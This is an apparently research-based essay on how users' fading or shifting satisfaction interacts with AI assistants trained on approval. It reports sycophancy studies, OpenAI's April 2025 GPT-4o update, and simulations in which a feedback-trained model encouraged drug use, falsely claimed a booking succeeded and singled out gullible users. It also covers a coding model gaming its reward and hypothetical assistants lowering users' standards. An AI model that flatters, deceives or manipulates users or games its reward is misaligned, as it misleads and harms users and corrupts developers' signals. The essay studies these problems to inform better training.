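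This isn't strong evidence against hedonic adaptation. The active users started out less satisfied than the other group (3.41 out of 5, compared with 3.73), so they had more room to improve. They rated the assistant they had been given, while the others rated AI in general. Most of them also received a free premium subscription, and about a quarter of the study's participants dropped out. Still, once the active users' satisfaction rose, the gain showed no clear sign of shrinking relative to the other group.

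Low expectations may have contributed to the rise, since some participants said they had expected little or no emotional intelligence from an AI and were pleasantly surprised. The first survey measured their satisfaction at the very start, before they had really used the assistant this way. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the first rating came after a conversation, so it already included any surprise. Measured satisfaction will tend to rise if a study starts before the surprise and fall if it starts just after.

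*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) is the longest investigation of flattery, with five studies and 3,075 participants in total. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to affirm users' views in a sycophantic version and to question them in a challenging version. For a neutral version, they used a second pass to remove any affirming language from the model's replies. In the main study, 1,364 Americans either discussed personal dilemmas with one of these versions, in 12 conversations over three weeks, or had no assigned AI.

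People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one from the start, and this difference grew over the three weeks. Their other ratings stayed flat or fell slightly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, by contrast, people felt less connected and understood each week. The two studies' questions and models weren't identical. The results may also differ because agreement about a new dilemma is fresh each time, while a chatbot's jokes and professed emotions soon become familiar. If so, how quickly warmth loses its appeal is a poor guide to how quickly flattery does, and a system rewarded for making people feel understood might keep flattering them because the reward wouldn't decline.

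In another of the five studies, 500 people had three exchanges with each of the three versions, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The study recorded only first impressions, so it can't show whether the preference would last.

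### Less satisfying conversations with people

Getting used to an assistant could also change how people react to everyone else. By the end of the three weeks, people who had used the sycophantic AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70. They spent just as much time with other people.

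This looks like the contrast effect that Brickman and colleagues reported in lottery winners, who took less pleasure in everyday activities than their neighbours did. An AI that understands people effortlessly would raise the standard they hold friends to, and a friend who needs the whole story explained would fall short. Ibrahim and colleagues favour this kind of explanation. In a study of 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand the same problem. The effect was small (0.18 standard deviations).

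The AI had this effect even though people still felt more understood by other people than by the AI. The difference was 0.56 points in the neutral group and only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group. If conversations with AI count towards a person's standard for conversation in general, the sycophantic group would have a higher standard than the neutral group, and the same chat with a friend would please them less.

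Ibrahim and colleagues found that this narrower gap statistically accounted for 41% of the effect on satisfaction, whereas feeling understood by the AI did not account for it on its own. They interpret this as evidence that people compared the AI with their friends. But the gap also shrinks when someone feels less understood by their friends, and that person would be less satisfied with their social life even without comparing their friends with a chatbot. The researchers randomised the AI's style, not the gap, so this analysis can't separate the two explanations.

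The sycophantic group reported feeling only slightly less understood by their friends than the neutral group did, and the difference (0.08 standard deviations) could easily be chance. This fits poorly with a contrast effect in which friends seem less understanding beside the AI. The contrast may instead be in effort, with friends seeming just as understanding but more tiring to talk to.

The conversations with friends may also have actually become worse. The sycophantic AI gave more self-centred advice than the other versions, and people were more inclined to follow it. Someone who followed that advice in an argument with their partner could come away less satisfied even if their standards hadn't changed. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation didn't make them blame the other person more. This counts against one version of the explanation, but three weeks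 of advice could have effects that a single conversation doesn't.

It's also unclear which group changed, because the comparison is between two kinds of AI, and the people with no assigned AI didn't complete the weekly surveys that asked about social satisfaction. The sycophantic AI may have lowered satisfaction, or the neutral one may have raised it, perhaps by helping people see the other side of a dispute.

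A contrast effect is therefore plausible but unproven, as it was for the lottery winners. To isolate it, researchers could ask people to rate the same recorded conversation between two friends before and after three weeks with each version. Because the recording stays the same, a larger drop in ratings among users of the sycophantic AI than among the others would mean that their standards had changed.

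## Have assistants trained on approval escalated?

The assistants in these trials kept the same manner throughout, but companies release new versions every few months. If fading satisfaction drives escalation, each version should offer more of what users like than the last. Released models did get warmer between 2023 and 2025. But the broadest measurement of sycophancy shows no rise since 2024, and the best-known case, in ChatGPT in April 2025, seems to have resulted more from training on first impressions than from fading satisfaction.

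### A rise doesn't require adaptation

Suppose a company retrains its assistant on users' reactions every three months. If adaptation drives escalation, users' response to the current flattery should weaken before retraining produces a more flattering version.

A simpler possibility is static approval-seeking, in which the amount of flattery is high but doesn't keep rising. People like a certain amount of flattery when they first see it, and training brings the assistant to that amount and keeps it there. Users may tire of it later, but their boredom either isn't recorded in the training data or doesn't change which answer gets the best reaction.

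A system of this second kind may still need many rounds of training to reach its level, so flattery can increase for a while even if users' standards stay the same. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) produced a steep increase of this sort in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users. In each round, the simulated users approved or disapproved of the assistant's replies, and training made the approved replies more likely. The assistant started as a small model that normally refused to do harm. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs, and claiming to have booked tickets when the booking tool had failed. Its behaviour grew more extreme until the reward levelled off. The simulated users had not become harder to please, so the assistant was only getting better at pleasing them.

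Real users would rarely reward a chatbot for encouraging addiction, so Williams and colleagues ran a version in which only 2% of the simulated users were gullible enough to do so. The assistant learned to recognise them from hints in their background and behaved properly with everyone else. The researchers tried mixing in safety training and using an AI judge to filter out bad conversations, but these remedies helped only in some settings and sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

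The assistants that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions showed a much milder effect with real people. Giving hearts more weight made the assistant more cheerful and led it to use more exclamation marks. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% with no weight on hearts to 2.0% with the lower weight and 2.8% with the higher one. Length changed by 2% or less, though the researchers had taken care that their reward model didn't favour long answers. All three versions were live at the same time, so the differences between them can't be due to users growing bored.

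People's taste for agreement doesn't need time to develop either. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) describes an analysis of human preference data from Anthropic, in which matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both the people and the models trained on their choices sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. A company could train on data like these once and get a sycophantic assistant.

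### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

Less than six months after Williams and colleagues published their simulations, OpenAI had trouble with feedback from real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the chatbot began telling people they were geniuses. When someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

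OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for things such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, said the company had not used thumbs data as an additional reward before. But OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes such reactions as a normal part of teaching its models, so they may already have played a smaller role.

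OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI released the model based on the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. In its first post, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

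This fits static approval-seeking better than escalation driven by adaptation. The flattery increased when OpenAI changed the reward, and the company doesn't mention in either account that it was trying to reverse an earlier drop in satisfaction. The test users were reacting to something new. The backlash also came within about two days, which is too fast for ordinary boredom. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm models lost their appeal over weeks. Many people probably found the model too flattering from the start, just as many participants in that trial found the warmest model too warm. Others may have kept liking it, since the people who complain loudest are not a random sample.

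However, the version that OpenAI restored dated from late March, and it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. Two increases in a row could be the start of a hedonic treadmill if users had already tired of March's flattery by the end of April, but there is no evidence that they had. The same two increases would occur if training was still moving the chatbot towards the level of flattery that people like at first sight.

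The average reaction was a poor guide to harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. It is hard to establish how far flattery was to blame, but so few people would barely affect an average rating, much like the gullible 2% of users in the simulations.

### Warmer models from 2023 to 2025

Kirk and colleagues gave the same 100 prompts to 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies from 1 to 10 for relationship-seeking, their term for the warmth they varied in the trial. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median 2025 model was at a dose of λ = 0.28, below the 0.5 that participants in the trial liked best.

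In the researchers' tests, raising λ by 1 added 2.39 points to an assistant's score. If the two sets of scores are comparable, released models were gaining about 0.4 units of λ a year, and the typical model would reach the best-liked dose in roughly seven months. Models released in 2026 should therefore help distinguish the two explanations. Warmth should level off near 0.5 under static approval-seeking, but keep rising past the amount newcomers like best under adaptation-driven escalation. The growth and timing estimates are rough, partly because the prompts came from a set written to bring out differences in warmth.

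Kirk and colleagues suggest that models have become warm because developers usually train on preferences from single interactions, when warmth appeals most. Their trial supports this explanation over adaptation, since it suggests that feedback from long-term users would have made models less warm. The argument isn't conclusive, because people used to moderate warmth might still come to want slightly more.

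Some of the warmth is deliberate. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a team at OpenAI that, over several years, changed ChatGPT's voice from a prudent robot's to a warm, empathetic friend's. A company can do this without rewarding the model for human reactions, by writing instructions and example answers in the style it wants.

Competition may also matter. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newest version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A target like this can cause escalation if the company has to keep winning back people who are losing interest. But the company can also meet it by attracting new users, who haven't tired of the product, and then first impressions matter most.

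These causes are hard to separate because they reinforce one another. A designer may choose a warm voice because test users like it in their first session, and those users' opinions may matter more when a rival is gaining ground. The rise across 100 models is consistent with any mixture of these causes.

### Sycophancy since 2024

In Kirk and colleagues' tests, the steering that made a model warmer also made it more sycophantic. One might therefore expect sycophancy to have risen along with warmth. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) looked for such a rise in 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading ones of September 2026. They sent each model 60 opening messages in which a user faces one of 30 decisions, such as how to invest some money, and leans one way or the other. Another model then counted the arguments for and against the user's leaning in each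 reply.

Every model gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. The first few models were somewhat less one-sided than later ones, but since 2024 the supporting share has fallen by 0.24 percentage points a year, which could easily be chance (p = 0.766). Conlon and Schwardmann's separate measures of flattery and agreement showed no significant trend either. The p-value for the supporting share implies a margin of error of about 1.6 points a year in either direction, so a slow rise is still possible, but it would be small compared with what a developer can do on purpose. When Conlon and Schwardmann instructed their chatbot to be more sycophantic, the supporting share rose from 62% to 77%.

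Static approval-seeking predicts sycophancy that is high but not rising. Conlon and Schwardmann also have evidence about why it might have stopped rising. In their experiment with 1,500 people, those who used the more sycophantic chatbot found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. The differences are tiny, but they are evidence against unmet demand for flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to users' "bliss point" for sycophancy.

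The experiment also suggests that flattery can become less persuasive without making people want more of it. On average, the ordinary chatbot's advice moved people away from their initial leaning, even though it was biased towards that leaning, and the effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly. Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this to experienced users expecting some flattery and discounting it. This resembles a moving standard, since only flattery beyond the usual amount has an effect. But the extra flattery made the chatbot slightly less popular, so a company would have gained nothing by escalating.

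These were mostly impersonal decisions, and people may want something different when they discuss their own lives. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which used personal dilemmas, just over half of people preferred to continue with the sycophantic version. Assistants' sycophancy also varies by topic. In a 2026 analysis quoted by Willison, Anthropic found it in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test built on investments and public policy could miss a rise in sycophancy confined to such topics.

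Sycophancy has also fallen when a company trained against it. By August 2025, OpenAI could more than offset whatever had been pushing flattery up that spring. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal to penalize flattery. On a fixed set of messages, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with live traffic, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

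Some users then complained that GPT-5 was cold, and said they felt they had lost a friend. By October customers could choose the chatbot's personality, and OpenAI was preparing to let it be friendlier again. The complaints may have come from a contrast effect, in which months with GPT-4o made an ordinary manner seem cold. But the same people might have found GPT-5 cold even if they had used it first. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, who weren't told which model they had, liked the later GPT-5.2 better than GPT-4o. This fits the contrast explanation, though they wanted help with decisions, not company.

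Sycophancy in Google's Gemini models rose and then fell. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, tested eight versions from three generations with 350 prompts designed to invite flattery or false agreement, and scored the answers from 1 (neutral) to 5 (sycophantic). Without any instruction to resist sycophancy, the average rose from 1.90 for generation 2.0 to 2.64 for generation 2.5. Across all test conditions, the least sycophantic generation 3.0 model scored 1.42, almost the same as Gemini 2.0 Flash at 1.43. A short instruction to put truth before agreement cut the average for all models from 2.21 to 1.16.

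Steady escalation on a hedonic treadmill wouldn't return to its starting point. A cycle in taste might, since an overused style should lose favor and regain it after a rest, but three generations are too few to distinguish such a cycle from a mistake that Google corrected. The scores also call for some caution because the main judge, a Gemini 3.0 model, was itself the lowest-scoring model in the test, and the five people who checked its verdicts were Keough and four acquaintances, three of whom were family.

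These trends depend on how researchers define sycophancy. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) cites two tests that ranked the same models in opposite orders. Gemini was the most sycophantic on a test of agreement with users' factual claims and the least on a test of subtler, more personal flattery. A company could therefore improve its model's results on one test while making them worse on the other.

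A sycophancy score may also fall because a model changes its answers less often in general. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt an answer suggested by the user with how often they adopt the same answer from a source described as reliable. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the answer came from the reliable source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic partly because it seldom adopts a suggested answer, even from a source described as reliable.

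### A study that could decide

All of this evidence covers either the models or the users, but not both. To find out whether changes in one cause changes in the other, researchers would have to follow both through several rounds of training.

Some companies already have most of the machinery for such escalation. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, retrains its coding model on live users' responses. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from user sessions, converts the responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it for faults and releases it, as often as every five hours. At one point the model learned to avoid penalties for bad code by asking clarifying questions instead of writing code. The share of replies in which it edited code fell steeply until the engineers changed the reward.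 Someone watching only the model's behaviour might have thought that users had come to prefer questions, when the cause was a flaw in the scoring.

Han and colleagues gave a fixed set of 10,000 prompts to ten successive versions of Meta's chatbot and scored the replies with a reward model trained on users' past heart reactions. The scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in hearts that live users gave. If users had quickly tired of the styles they used to like, their old reactions should have predicted new ones less well. This test is weak, though, because each live trial compared versions over the same period, so a general decline in enthusiasm would have cancelled out.

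A proper experiment could randomly assign people to three groups, all starting with the same moderately warm assistant and using it every weekday for two or three months. The first group would keep the original version throughout, and its ratings would show how quickly a constant level of warmth loses its appeal. The second group's assistant would learn each week from that group's reactions, which come from increasingly experienced users. The third group's assistant would learn only from newcomers, with new people recruited each week to rate it. Every week the researchers would measure the warmth of each version on the same saved prompts. They would also give some people in each group a slightly warmer or cooler version for a day, to see whether the level of warmth people like best had changed.

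| Measurement | Escalation driven by adaptation | Static approval-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the unchanged assistant | Fall, and warmer versions follow in the second group | May fall, but warmth doesn't respond |
| Warmth of the two retrained assistants | The one trained on experienced users keeps pulling ahead | Both level off at about the same warmth |
| Best-liked dose | Rises with experience | Is the same for newcomers and experienced users |

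A third possible result is that the assistant trained on experienced users would become less warm than the one trained on newcomers, because those users had tired of the warmth. Kirk and colleagues' trial makes this a serious possibility.

The researchers would need to limit how far either assistant could drift, because the simulated assistants learned to manipulate people within a few rounds. They would also need to read conversations with vulnerable participants separately. If 2% of people are easy to manipulate, a study of 2,000 would include about 40 of them, too few to affect the average rating much even if the assistant treated all of them badly.

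## Which reaction should count: the first, the later or the considered one

Training an assistant on newcomers' reactions may give it a different manner than training it on the reactions of people who have used it for months. The developer has to decide whose reactions to trust, which depends on what the rating is for. A rating can be evidence of another quality, such as whether an answer is correct, or the reaction can itself be the purpose of the output, as with a joke.

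### A correct answer and a tired joke

Suppose a user rates an assistant's answers to tax questions. In January the user gives correct answers 4.6 stars on average and wrong ones 3.1. By June the user has become harder to please, and the averages have fallen to 4.1 and 2.6. Between those months, the developer has replaced a version that got 80% of the questions right with one that gets 90% right. The old version averaged 4.30 stars in January and the new one averages 3.95 in June, so a developer who relied on these averages would bring back the less accurate version.

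Adaptation is a measurement error here, because the user's mood has no bearing on whether the tax advice was right. The developer can correct it by asking the user to rate some saved answers again, much as Chen and colleagues used frozen models to remove the drift in Arena's votes. If the saved answers' ratings have fallen by half a star, the developer raises the June average by half a star, to 4.45.

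Suppose a companion chatbot opens every evening's conversation with the same teasing joke. The user rates the joke 80 out of 100 for fun on the first evening and 40 a month later. Adding back the missing 40 points would reward the chatbot for repeating a joke that no longer amuses the user. A new user might still rate it 80, but it has become a worse opening for this one.

A companion's tone is harder to judge than a joke. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement also fades in long human relationships, while healthy attachment deepens. Users might rate a familiar greeting as less fun and still want to hear it, so the developer would need to ask them about more than fun before changing it.

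Evidence on flattery counts against the view that approval is what makes an output good. In two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated a sycophantic AI's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic one's, and their stated likelihood of using it again was 13% higher. Yet the sycophantic AI also left them less inclined to act for other people's benefit. Advice about a quarrel also affects the other person involved, who doesn't rate it.

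### Four candidates

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use an imaginary user called Bob to show how much the choice of reaction matters. An AI can leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. He values being shown them at −100 before he believes them and at +100 afterwards. Suppose the AI shows them to him for three rounds, and that leaving him alone would score 0.

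| Standards used to judge the three rounds | Total score |
|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 |
| Bob's at the time of each round | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 |

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, an AI rewarded for a user's reactions at the time, or for his verdict at the end, would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They compare eight rules for choosing whose standards count and find that every rule either encourages influence the person may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be much use.

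The first reaction is useful because the system has not yet had time to influence the person. It's also easy to collect, and a newcomer may notice qualities that a regular user has stopped seeing. But it includes the appeal of novelty, and most use happens after that has worn off. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, it had largely worn off by the end. Holding to someone's initial standards can also stop them from changing for the better. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot learns what a client, Charlie, approves of at the start. If Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

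The reaction after repeated exposure comes from someone who knows the product, and it describes what most use will be like. Its weakness is that people can get used to things that matter. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, cite studies in which people with kidney failure or paraplegia reported moods fairly close to those of healthy people. If only the adapted reaction counted, preventing kidney failure would seem to achieve little. Likewise, an assistant that saved its user an hour a day would get no credit once the user took the hour for granted.

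Total felt experience adds up how the person feels at every moment, so it includes both the early delight and the later boredom. Kahneman proposed judging public policy by a measure of this kind. Such a measure can show that people chose badly, which a standard based on their choices can't do because it assumes that whatever they choose makes them better off.

Loewenstein and Ubel share that criticism of choice, but they think felt experience leaves out too much. They asked colostomy patients, who live without normal bowel function, to imagine having 120 months to live and say how many they would give up to have normal function for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, although the patients' moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. The patients knew what the condition was like, so ignorance can't explain their answer.

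The patients' adaptation seems to have been real, rather than a result of lowering their idea of a good mood. Loewenstein and Ubel checked for this in people with diabetes or emphysema, who rated their own condition as less bad than healthy people rated it. Both groups also rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff and a long commute to quadriplegia, and the two groups used the scale similarly. Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that moods don't capture, such as meaning and the range of activities open to them. This would also help to explain why the Swedish lottery winners were more satisfied with their lives without clearly feeling happier.

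A considered judgment comes afterwards, from someone who knows how things turned out and has had time to think. It can take account of feelings, facts and anything else the person cares about. Loewenstein and Ubel favour a version of this in which people decide for themselves after learning in detail how each option feels to those who live with it. For public decisions, they suggest that a random sample of citizens hear from experts and deliberate.

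Even informed people make mistakes. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a choice between two operations for colon cancer. The first cures 80% of patients, and 20% die. The second also cures 80% without complications, but only 16% die, and 4% survive with a complication such as a colostomy. More than 90% of people said they would prefer each of the complications to death, yet most chose the first operation. People resisted attempts to correct this. Careful reflection is also too slow for everyday use, since nobody will deliberate over fifty routine emails.

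It seems best to choose which reaction to count based on the type of output. For a tax answer, checking the facts is better than asking for any reaction. For a joke, the listener's reaction at the time is hard to improve on, even when they are hearing it for the thirtieth time. The case for a considered judgment is strongest for advice about a job or a relationship, because the advice has consequences that the person can't yet see.

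### Raising ratings by lowering standards

Rewarding a system for later reactions gives it time to change the person who is reacting. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for junk food. The assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which might have horrified her at the start.

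The simple rule for a moving standard shows how strong this incentive could be. Suppose a user's standard starts at 5 and moves a fifth of the way towards the quality of each answer, and the system is rewarded only for the reaction to the twentieth answer. If every answer has the maximum quality of 10, the standard rises to 9.93 before the last answer, which earns a reaction of only 0.07. If the first nineteen answers are worthless, the standard falls to 0.07 and a top-quality twentieth answer earns 9.93.

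Counting all twenty reactions removes the benefit of this trick, because steady quality then earns 24.7 in total and the trick earns −14.7. But a system might also lower the user's standard by talking, for example by convincing the user that no assistant could do better. If the standard drops by 2 at once, reactions rise by 2, 1.6, 1.28 and so on, which adds up to 10. If adaptation is complete, the system would gain the same 10 by making every future answer 2 points better, because the user would get used to the improvement at the same rate.

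Partial adaptation makes the improvement more valuable. If the user subtracts only 60% of the standard, the improvement adds 21.9 over twenty answers and the excuse adds 5.9. The system might still favor the excuse, because it's probably much easier to produce and can be repeated.

Considered judgments can also be influenced. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, describes about 50 cases in which users came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts of reality, and often acted on them. Most expressed continued belief rather than regret. In another group of about 50, users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. Both kinds of case were very rare. A delayed rating would capture the regret about the messages, but it would probably record the users who still held distorted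 beliefs as satisfied.

Carroll and colleagues propose a safeguard called unambiguous desirability. A system's behaviour passes only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of standards the person could come to hold. The safeguard protects Bob because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. But because any possible future self can veto a behaviour, sometimes only inaction passes.

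A less demanding precaution is to have users repeatedly rate the same saved answers, including some bad ones. If a user starts to rate the bad answers more highly, their standard has probably fallen. This wouldn't prove manipulation, because ratings can also inflate without it. Chen and colleagues cite research on an online labour market where average feedback scores rose sharply without a matching rise in quality.

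### Repeated and delayed ratings

The most direct way to learn how fast a feature loses its appeal is to ask the same people repeatedly, as Kirk and colleagues did. They measured the decline but didn't train an assistant on it. A developer could do so by rewarding a feature for its average appeal over a month instead of its appeal on the first day. The main drawbacks are the time and money this takes. Even in the shorter trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all 12 sessions. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time a month of ratings has been collected.

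Delayed ratings suit answers that people can judge only after acting on them. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation after it ends and again when they open an email on the same subject, a sign that they may have acted on the answer. Over two weeks, eight people rated 71 conversations twice, about 44 hours apart on average. Their trust in the answer changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of those. One participant had confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's answer, and then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed.

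Trust fell by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). This was the only significant change among the five qualities compared, so it could easily be due to chance. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also can't tell whether people had become better judges, had come to expect more, or were showing hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as obvious once it has happened.

The method is also intrusive. The extension has to read users' emails, and it records their browsing, although the history stays on their computers unless they agree to share it. The questions may also change people's standards. One participant said the repeated surveys had made them more aware of how readily chatbots affirm their users.

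Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want companies to offer an optional mode trained for users' long-term well-being. They describe someone who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a love interest still likes them. The reply "They're probably just busy" is comforting each time, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation. They propose following up with willing users days or weeks later, at first only to evaluate the assistant and then, if the measures prove valid, to train it.

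Comparing whole conversations by how much regret they led to would take the most resources of the possible signals. Using a model to predict, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out would take fewer. Scoring single replies for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user to live with uncertainty, would take the fewest. Anderson and colleagues haven't tested any of this. They accept that follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy problems, and that an assistant trained for people's own good could become paternalistic. They therefore want users to choose the mode and to be able to overrule it.

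### Training with simulated hindsight

Real consequences take time to appear and some do harm, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates them. In its main example, a simulated customer asks a shopping chatbot about three products whose features only the chatbot knows, then decides whether to buy. Another step works out the result, for instance that the new television lacks the 8K resolution the customer needed. An evaluator judges which of two conversations was better only after this step. Exaggerating a product's features doesn't change them, so the chatbot has much less to gain from it.

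A language model played both the customers and the evaluators during training. Liang and colleagues then tested the chatbots on 200 real people, who had to shop for products with particular features. True utility in the table is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
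| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots almost equally at the end of the conversation, even though one of them left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is clearer evidence than the flattery experiments gave that people can approve of bad advice. Training with hindsight also improved results on other tasks. On tests of hallucination, where a higher score means fewer invented facts, the model scored 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training with hindsight.

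Hindsight corrects for missing information, which is a different problem from fading pleasure. The participants learned a checkable fact a few minutes after their first rating, which was too soon for any pleasure to fade. To train a chatbot's sense of humour this way, a developer would have to simulate how funny the user would find a joke the thirtieth time they heard it, and any error in that simulation would become part of the reward.

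Researchers have since applied hindsight, without human raters, to AI agents that carry out tasks in a software environment. *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training procedure that scores an agent's recorded action again with its consequence in view. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) objects that judging by outcomes alone rewards a lucky success as much as a well-founded one. Luck could also distort human ratings. A sensible restaurant recommendation might lose marks because the chef was ill that night.

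### Varied outputs and separate questions

If people tire of a particular style, a developer can vary it. The experiments with food and television suggest that this would slow the decline, but they didn't involve AI assistants.

Variation can also improve the measurement. Suppose an assistant leaves out its opening joke in a random fifth of replies. If a regular user rates those replies as highly as the rest, the joke no longer adds anything for that person, whether or not their general standard has changed. The drawbacks are that some replies are worse than they need to be and the assistant becomes less predictable. A user who relies on a fixed format for work may not want any variety.

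Developers can also ask people to rate how enjoyable an answer was separately from how useful it was. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, the appeal of warmth faded while ratings of helpfulness stayed steady, and a single overall score would have mixed the two.

But people don't always answer the questions separately. Flattery raised ratings of quality in the experiments on prosocial intentions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people who discussed their opinions with an AI rated an objective version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic version 4.47. An AI can disagree respectfully, so the respect scores probably partly measured agreement. Extra questions also take users' time, and the developer still has to decide how to weigh enjoyment against usefulness.

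### When people are right to expect more

Correcting ratings for rising standards assumes the old standard was right. But Arena's voters may have become "pickier" partly because they noticed more flaws. A user who has learned to check an assistant's references, and now marks down answers with invented ones, has become a better judge. A developer who adjusted those scores back up would discard useful information about the answers' quality.

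Standards can also rise because something better is available. A user who knows that a rival assistant reads handwriting reliably has good reason to be annoyed by one that doesn't. Many improvements happen because customers stop accepting flaws they used to tolerate, and a company that treated every fall in satisfaction as drift would have an excuse not to improve its product.

In an example from Loewenstein and Ubel, the higher standard even reduces the person's pleasure. A wine connoisseur may enjoy an ordinary glass less than a novice does, and it isn't clear that the rare great bottle makes up for it. Yet Loewenstein and Ubel suspect that most connoisseurs wouldn't want their old palate back, because they would lose the ability to appreciate what they now taste.

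These are good reasons to keep the raw ratings. A developer can use corrected scores or paired comparisons to tell which version is better, and raw ratings to tell whether that version is good enough yet. When standards rise, the developer should improve whatever people have come to expect more of. If users have become stricter about accuracy, making the system more charming might restore its rating but wouldn't give them the accuracy they want.

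The example of the connoisseur also suggests that whether a new standard deserves to be met depends on whether the person, knowing how it arose, would want to be rid of it. Someone who now spots false references would presumably want to keep that ability. But a person who has begun to find friends tiring after three weeks with a flattering chatbot might well prefer to return to how they felt before, and more flattery would be a poor way to help them.
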